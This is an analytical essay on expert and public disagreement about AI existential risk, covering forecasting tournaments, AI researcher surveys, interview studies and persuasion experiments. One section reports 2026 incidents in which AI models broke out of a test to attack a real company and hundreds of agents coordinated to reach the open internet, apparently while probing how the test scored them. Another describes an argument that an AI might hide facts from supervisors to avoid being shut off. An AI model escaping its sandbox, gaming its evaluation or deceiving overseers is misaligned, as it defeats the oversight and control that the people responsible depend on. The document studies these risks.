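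The institute's summary gives no matching medians for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them and the experts has narrowed on catastrophe as it has on AI progress. It does give both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70% and the median expert at 62%, so the superforecasters were no less worried than the experts about harm of that size.

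The scenarios may make a better test possible later. The median expert said that rapid progress would raise the risk by 2100 from 2% to 10%. If AI becomes that capable by 2030, the institute can check whether the same people give the higher figure. The panel's published results do not show how likely experts think the rapid scenario is. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that the institute had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, then described the answer as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

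### The skeptics' cruxes and the incidents of 2026

One of the strongest cruxes from the eight-week exchange was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. According to a Bloomberg article that the Greek news site insider.gr republished in September, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI and METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

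These events resemble part of what the skeptics said would worry them, since AI systems got past the limits people had set and attacked a real company. The crux required more, including an AI's ability to copy itself and to keep running when people try to switch it off, and breaking out of a test doesn't establish either. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which falls short of a general pursuit of resources. Experts may disagree about what even a clear finding would mean. When METR and the institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about hypothetical signs that AI was speeding up its own development, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) noted significant disagreement about how to interpret them.

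A skeptic might still need to change her estimate if the incidents made the full finding more likely. Suppose she gave the median skeptic's answers in 2023: a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, a 1% chance of the finding, and a 1% risk of catastrophe given the finding. Her estimate without the finding must then have been about 0.09%. If the incidents raised her chance of the finding to 30%, her risk estimate should rise to about 0.36% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.09). That is more than triple her original estimate but still far below the concerned group's 20%. A low estimate today is therefore not a sign that a skeptic has ignored the evidence.

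She might also point to news that fits many skeptics' expectation that people would respond to danger before it became catastrophic. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey on risk closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. After the break-ins became public, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to do so. Concerned people can answer that the industry's calls came after the systems had escaped control, and that calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

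The skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that numbers for this risk are guesses presented as measurements, because no validated model produces them. They republished the essay in 2026, saying that the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel. Their objection is to the method, so reports of AI systems misbehaving don't answer it. If they are right, a change from 0.1% to 0.36% may only mean that a person guessed differently on another day.

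The institute does not appear to have formally resolved any of the 2023 cruxes or surveyed the eleven skeptics again. Most of the cruxes come due in 2030, although those about whether something will happen by then could resolve earlier if it happens. The institute's panel cannot substitute for the skeptics because it is a different group, and its tenth survey closed on 7 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The skeptics' 2023 answers are on record, so the institute could ask them now how likely they think each crux is and how high they put the risk of catastrophe. A skeptic who thought the METR finding had become much more likely, but still put the risk at 0.1%, would have to explain why her 2023 answers no longer held.

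## AI experts' familiarity with safety concepts and their answers to the arguments

Unfamiliarity is harder to blame for skepticism among AI researchers than among superforecasters, because the researchers clearly know the technology. Yampolskiy answers that people who build AI systems may still know little about how those systems could do harm. Field's survey, published in January 2025, measured how well AI experts know the main ideas of safety research and whether the experts who know them least also worry least.

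Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning for at least a year or had published a peer-reviewed paper. Most had published at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and about 100 were PhD students. Around 10%, or 111 people, responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working on the survey.

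### Which terms the experts knew

Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The table shows the share of respondents who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

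| Term | Field | Never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | Safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Safety | 77% |

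In the survey's table, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract's claim that only 21% "had heard of" the term doesn't fit the table. The 21% are the experts who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.

Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forty-three percent agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Many respondents who would count as skeptics in this survey therefore think the danger is exaggerated but still deserves attention.

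### A small correlation and a handful of safety researchers

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity was associated with about 5% of the variation in agreement. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The safety researchers could produce a correlation of this size without any help from the other 90% of the sample. They gave "overstated" an average of 1.57, against about 3.3 for everyone else, and they know the vocabulary because it is their job. Suppose that familiarity and opinion were completely unrelated among the other respondents, and among the safety researchers too. The two groups' different averages would still create a correlation across the whole sample, of size

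*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*

where *p* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, *a* is the gap between the groups in familiarity and *b* is the gap in opinion, both in standard deviations. With *p* at 0.093, the first part is 0.084. The opinion gap is 1.73 points, or 1.45 standard deviations. To reach 0.23, the familiarity gap has to be about 1.9 standard deviations.

That gap is large but believable. If familiarity is scored from 0 to 4, the published percentages suggest a standard deviation of about 1.3. For a gap that large, the safety researchers would need to average around 3.6, between "know a fair amount" and "know it well", while everyone else averaged about 1, "heard of it". People on an AI safety fellowship could easily score that high on one of their field's basic terms.

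Every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), so only about seven of them seem to have rated the statements. With seven raters, the required familiarity gap rises to about 2.1 standard deviations, which is still possible.

Safety researchers probably don't explain all of the link between familiarity and worry, though. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had about 26 people, about four of whom agreed. None of the safety researchers can have agreed, given their average of 1.29. If all of them were in that group and we take them out, the share who agreed rises to between a fifth and a quarter, still well below 41%. But that leaves fewer than twenty people to compare with everyone else. The correlation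 among academics alone would be a much better test of whether knowing the ideas goes with worry.

### Worry may come before the vocabulary

Even a strong correlation between academics' familiarity with safety concepts and their concern about AI would not show which came first. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its safety, and will soon come across terms like "instrumental convergence", while people who think the subject is misguided have little reason to learn them. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that other people doubt it out of ignorance. A third factor could also explain the correlation. For example, researchers who expect very capable AI within ten years may both read more about safety and worry more.

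Field says only that skepticism "may" stem from unfamiliarity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how existential risk from AI affects economic growth, drops this caution and cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety considerations varies. The survey measured exposure and opinion at the same time, so it cannot show that differences in exposure cause the disagreement.

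In the same data, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. It is unsafe to conclude from this that they worry because they know less about how AI works, for the same reasons that it is unsafe to conclude from the first correlation that skeptics are uninformed.

### Knowing a term and knowing an argument

Knowing the vocabulary is also a rough measure of whether someone has encountered the arguments. For example, 43% of these experts barely knew the term "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training examples. Engineers train a great many AI systems this way, so many of these experts must do it regularly without calling it that.

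A similar pattern seems to hold for instrumental convergence. Although 63% of respondents barely knew the term, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term describes. At least 14% therefore accepted the idea while barely knowing the term. Others may know the term but have only a vague sense of the reasoning behind it. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked it.

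Two of the four safety terms have little to do with the case for worry. A person can find the argument for catastrophe convincing without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition, one person's early proposal for what goals to give an AI. Not knowing the term suggests that someone hasn't spent much time on safety forums, but it is only weak evidence that doing so would change their mind.

### Four texts and 87 readers

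Giving people something to read and measuring their opinions before and after gets around the problem of which came first. Field did this in the second half of the survey. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook
- an extract from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
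- an extract from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had put the risk at 0.5% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report
- an article from the magazine *WIRED* about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents liked Russell's text best. After reading, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

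The experiment could have missed a large effect because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of *n* people, the difference must be about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For groups of 22, that is 0.84 standard deviations, or a full point on the five-point scale for "overstated". Comparing each person's change in opinion would be more sensitive. If answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.6 points. Safety researchers and everyone else differ by 1.7 points, so a text could have moved its readers a third of the way to the safety researchers' position and the experiment could still have missed it.

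Field suggests that people resisted the texts because they hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive. This fits poorly with his suggestion that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since unfamiliar people should have been the easiest to persuade. Alternatively, five minutes may have been too short, or the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

Some respondents also had specific objections. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and wrote that if transistors kept shrinking forever, engineers would eventually make them smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. The objection may be unfair to the text, but it shows that the respondent followed the argument and rejected a step in it.

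### Putting the arguments to researchers in person

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, draws lessons from 97 interviews with AI researchers, in which the interviewer could explain an argument, answer questions and find out where the researcher disagreed. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another major conference, in 2021. Other people recommended the remaining five. Field later took his nine statements from the objections in 42 of these interviews.

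Gates asked whether very capable general AI would ever arrive, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, and pointed out that such wishes are hard to translate into mathematics. The second argument was about incentives. The AI chief executive might notice that its plans fail whenever people switch it off, and so leave inconvenient facts out of a memo to its supervisors.

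| Claim | Researchers who answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will arrive eventually | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Systems won't do exactly what designers intended, which is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The columns add up to more than the number of people who answered because some researchers took both positions during the conversation, including at least 18 on the first argument. The published analysis counts anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, which gives 58% for the first argument and 60% for the second. Counting only people who never rejected the argument gives at most 39% and 44%. Both methods are defensible, and together they suggest that the researchers were split roughly evenly.

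The most common objection to the first argument was that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. Others said that testing would catch the failures before release, that nobody would design the system's objective so badly, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and that society copes even though employees and companies often pursue goals that others don't share. Researchers mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would avoid objectives that create such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large risks were more serious.

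These are objections to the arguments' premises, and several resemble the superforecasters' reasons for doubting that AI failures would grow into a permanent loss of control. But most of the researchers interviewed had not thought much about the world fifty years ahead. Some of their objections are therefore first reactions, which an hour of reading might have strengthened or removed.

### Did it matter whether they had heard it before?

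About 76% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. All the interviewees then heard the same arguments, which makes the interviews a better test than Field's correlation of whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism.

About 25 of the roughly 39 researchers who had heard of AI alignment (64%) accepted the first argument, compared with 30 of the roughly 57 who had not (53%). With groups this small, the difference of 11 percentage points could easily be chance. Gates concluded from several such comparisons that people who have already heard of AI safety or alignment are more likely to sympathize with the arguments, "weakly but fairly robustly".

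The best evidence in these interviews that skepticism reflects unfamiliarity comes from the 30 AI researchers who had apparently never heard the term "alignment" and agreed that the problem was real when someone explained it. But nearly half of the newcomers rejected the argument after a full explanation. About a third of those who already knew of alignment also rejected it, and unfamiliarity can't explain their skepticism.

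Accepting the argument also falls well short of expecting a catastrophe. Gates didn't ask for a probability, and a researcher could agree that misaligned AI is dangerous in the way that cars are. Some may have agreed out of politeness, because the interviewer had just spent ten minutes making the case. Gates and one other person sorted the answers into categories without systematically checking each other's work.

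Of 58 researchers who answered a question about whether they had changed their minds on anything, 24 (41%) said yes. That share is too high an estimate for the whole group of 97, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had, the share would be 25%.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new in their work because of it. These figures are high for one conversation, and much larger than any effect of Field's five minutes of reading. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded later,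 or they may have found clearer reasons for doubt.

Prior beliefs about timing mattered more. Gates found that believing advanced AI would eventually arrive was nearly a precondition for worrying about it, and that people who thought it never would hardly ever reported changing their minds. Still, nine of the 30 who said "never" at some point in the conversation also gave a date. In the four cases the analysis checked, the researchers gave the date after saying "never", so they seem to have conceded.

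Among the researchers' background characteristics, university rank was more strongly linked to their answers than having heard of AI safety. Those who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37, and their papers had more citations on average. That makes it hard to argue that only the field's weaker researchers take the danger seriously. But Gates compared many characteristics without correcting for links that would appear by chance. Higher-ranked universities may also have more people who discuss AI safety.

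### Disagreements on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied what prominent people say when they explain their views at length, using almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, and the guests include AI researchers, company founders and investors.

Two language models separately summarized what each guest had said about AI's effects, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and settled on one. The models also labelled each premise as a claim about present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest and looked for contradictory premises in the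 resulting 9,182 pairs.

For each pair of people, the models also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the pair resolved another disagreement. The table compares the root disagreements about each type of premise with those expected if people disagreed about each type as often as they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
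| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The clearest example is a comparison of Yampolskiy and LeCun, whose risk estimates are near opposite ends of the range. LeCun argued that intelligence will rise gradually, so developers can add safeguards as they go, and compared this with the decades of improvements that made jet engines safe. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superhuman system to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven contradictions between the two men's positions and traced them to three disagreements about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

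LeCun clearly knew the case for concern, since he answered it point by point. He may be wrong on all three questions, but he and Yampolskiy can each say what the other believes and why it matters. Fridman invites people who are famous partly for their opinions, so a typical skeptic probably couldn't do the same.

Koçak and colleagues note that their results agree with those of the eight-week exchange, where the two sides also differed more about causes and forecasts than about values. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the method handles disputes about what counts as good evidence badly. The skeptics in the exchange distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future, whatever the steps were. On the podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen similarly complained that claims about AI destroying humanity offer no testable hypotheses. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme has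 no separate category for this kind of dispute. When the models gave such disputes a label outside the scheme, the researchers counted them as disagreements about values.

Humans checked only part of the process. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the models' summaries rather than with the interviews, and they did not check the later step in which the models identified who disagreed about what. The models also filled in premises that guests had left unstated, and 42.5% of the value judgements came from these added premises.

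The researchers analysed what guests said, which they note may differ from the reasoning behind the guests' views, and they make no claim about why anyone holds an opinion. However, across all the interview topics, from jobs to existential risk, guests who worked in industry were less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions. Self-interest could explain this, as could their experience with the technology or the kind of people who take such jobs.

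## Large surveys of AI researchers by expertise, employer and prior thought

Field's and Gates's samples had about a hundred people each, too few to compare groups of researchers reliably. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers in four rounds since 2016, enough to compare researchers in industry with academics, and people who have thought a lot about advanced AI with people who have hardly considered it.

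### Four rounds of estimates

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them, about 15% of those the emails reached. The researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, so only some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities.

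AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new risk estimates. The last column shows when researchers collectively expected a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

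| Round | Respondents | Median risk estimate | Mean risk estimate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (different question) | | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is the median probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

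The median answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of three wordings they saw. In 2024, the share across all three wordings was 51%. The mean across the three rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so some of the rise could come from a change in who answered.

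### Researchers who had thought more about it

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little", for people who could not remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in it. On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little or very little.

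The unfamiliarity diagnosis predicts a difference in this direction. But a median of 9% means that at most half of the people who had thought more gave 10% or higher, compared with between 41% and 51% of the whole sample. A difference of a few percentage points in that share could therefore produce the whole gap in medians. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them.

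One table in their 2024 preprint makes the difference look very large. All respondents were asked to divide 100% among five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. According to the table, 71% of those who had thought more gave the worst outcome a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less.

The 71% figure can't be right. Another table in the preprint lists a median of 5% for the worst outcome in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group went above 10%. The figure also conflicts with the overall result, in which 38% of all respondents gave that outcome at least 10%. If 71% of the 1,113 who had thought more and 34% of the 621 who had thought less did so, only about 3% of the other 970 respondents could have.

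The 71% was most likely swapped with the 41% printed just above it, which is labeled as the share of the same group who gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance. If the correct figure is 41%, the share among the remaining 970 is about 37%, between the other two groups, and the gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to seven. This would also fit AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, which says that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers".

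The answers of respondents who had barely considered the subject are harder to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism. Their median estimate was 5%, about 13 times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100 in the persuasion tournament. The survey question was broader, since it had no deadline and included disempowerment, but it is still odd that these respondents were so much less skeptical than people who had spent months on the subject. Some of them may have used 5% loosely to mean "unlikely".

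Many researchers also attributed concern about AI to unfamiliarity with the field. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, about 11% said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent. Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

### Employer, region and seniority

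In 2023, people in industry and academics both gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. When they divided 100% among five outcomes, both groups also gave the worst one a median of 5%. They differed only on the hopeful outcomes. People in industry gave medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" and 30% for "on balance good", while academics gave 10% and 25%. If financial interest affected these answers, it made people slightly more enthusiastic about the benefits without making them dismiss catastrophe.

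This is evidence against the conflict-of-interest version of the bias diagnosis, though it has gaps. Because so many people answer 5%, two groups can share that median even if one has far more people at 1% or at 20%. "Industry" also includes anyone at a company who publishes research, and many of them would lose little if governments restricted the most advanced AI. The people with the most at stake work at the companies building those systems. Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented in the newest round, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

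Region made more difference than employer. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, while those from North America and Europe gave 5%. The Asian-educated group also expected high-level machine intelligence eleven years earlier than everyone else. But on the five-outcome question they gave the worst outcome 5%, as others did, and were more hopeful than North Americans about the best one. Since the gap on the extinction questions doesn't appear there, it is too little to support a theory about regional attitudes.

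Neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence. The preprint compares risk estimates only by employer, region and prior thought, so it doesn't show whether senior researchers worry less. Specialism seems to matter little. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey from two machine learning conferences to six venues, some of which cover AI more widely. In the version published by the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found similar opinions in the old and new groups.

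### Who doesn't answer

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply, which creates non-response bias if they would have answered differently from those who did. Many suspect that people worried about AI are keener to take part. AI Impacts accepts that this is probably true of safety researchers, a handful of whom wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

Even a modest difference in willingness to reply could move the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%. Suppose such people make up a share *s* of all researchers and are *k* times as likely to reply as the rest. Their share among respondents is then

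*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Among respondents, 57.8% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share among all researchers is exactly half, this group must have been about 1.37 times as likely to respond as everyone else, with response rates of roughly 17% and 13%. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5%. The difference would have to be far larger for the worry to be rare. If researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would still be about 17%, compared with 38% in the survey.

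AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few skeptics can have quit when extinction came up. AI Impacts adds that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned.

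Its best evidence is again the 5% median among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. Safety researchers and activists are unlikely to describe themselves that way, so an excess of them can't explain the result. The sample could still be skewed in a subtler way. An invitation about the future of AI may appeal to people who expect AI to change the world, whether or not they have thought about extinction, while researchers who find such speculation silly may delete it.

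Response bias can also make a survey understate researchers' concern. Researchers with a first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average and gave higher risk estimates, so a representative sample would probably have been slightly more worried. Women were about 66% as likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. Nobody knows which way employees of the leading AI companies would shift the results, because their interests might lower their estimates and their knowledge of unreleased systems might raise them.

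In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take its survey why they refused. Only twelve answered, and two of them had refused partly to prevent effects they expected the survey to have, such as increasing support for slowing AI progress or drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Two people are too few to generalize from, but their refusals would make the remaining respondents look more worried on average.

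Critics of the surveys also point out that Open Philanthropy, which takes AI risk seriously, paid for the 2023 round. AI Impacts replies that funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Anyone who discounts industry researchers' opinions because of who pays them should be equally wary of the surveys, although readers can check far more in the surveys' published methods than in a researcher's private opinion.

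### What the question was

Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Answers to the general version had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. Its answers were higher, with a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same catastrophe from any AI-related cause. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. In the five-outcome question, the mean for the worst outcome was only 9%, perhaps because people had to leave room for the other four.

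An open question produces very different results. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Skeptics can fairly cite this as a sign that researchers rarely worry about it most. It doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

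AI Impacts found a similar order of priorities in 2024 when it asked people to rate a list of scenarios. Of the respondents, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys therefore conflict less than the gap between 3% and 10% suggests. AI Impacts reports that O'Donovan's response rate was about 4% and objects that the choice of whom to invite was not transparent. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, but a low response rate would matter as much for O'Donovan's survey as for its own.

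Recruitment can affect survey answers more than wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general extinction question for people attending a talk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two polls, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

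The same selection effect is extreme in surveys of AI safety specialists, including the few specialists in Field's sample. At most about 10% of the 2023 AI Impacts sample could have been safety specialists, since only 10.3% said AI safety was a particular interest.

In 2024, 34% of researchers said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds, but measuring how many would require asking a similar sample the same question.

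### Building AI and forecasting its effects

Researchers who train AI systems know things that bear on the risk, such as how reliably a system learns what its designers intended. But whether a dangerous failure grows into a permanent loss of control also depends on how governments, companies and armies respond, and machine learning researchers have no special training in predicting that. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI and say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among them.

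Researchers' forecasts are inconsistent even on the timing of AI progress, where the researchers should be strongest. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of them for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and asked the other half for its probability by a given year. The forecast for an even chance was 17 years away with the first question and 34 years away with the second. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

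Many researchers accept part of the case for concern on questions where their technical knowledge applies. In 2023, AI Impacts gave them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. They also rated how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on that trait, so a researcher could understand the argument and accept Russell's point, but still give a low estimate of catastrophe because they doubt that AI systems will seek power.

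Grace and colleagues respond to doubts about forecasting skill by arguing that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels out individual errors in opposite directions, but not an error that most of the researchers share, such as a tendency to answer 5% whenever they mean "small". The public may make this error, since people who answered in odds in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment gave far lower estimates than those who used percentages. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents did the same, since someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally type 0% or 1%. It also expects that people who had thought longer about the subject would have corrected such an error, but their estimates were slightly higher. Nobody has yet tested this by asking AI researchers to answer in odds.

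## Randomized experiments that show risk arguments to the public

AI Impacts' surveys couldn't show whether researchers gave higher risk estimates because they had thought about advanced AI, or thought about it because they were worried. Experimenters can test whether an argument changes people's answers by choosing at random who reads it. The two groups will then be similar, on average, in age, politics, earlier opinions and anything else that might affect their answers. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

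Many studies instead question the same people before and after they read something. This is weaker evidence, because some participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Others start with a careless or extreme answer and give a more ordinary one the second time regardless of what they read, an effect called regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, a control group chatted about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs. If belief in the conspiracy had also fallen in that group, the arguments could not have been the only cause.

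### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as biased systems and misinformation. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

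Participants saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings.

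| Outcome rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |

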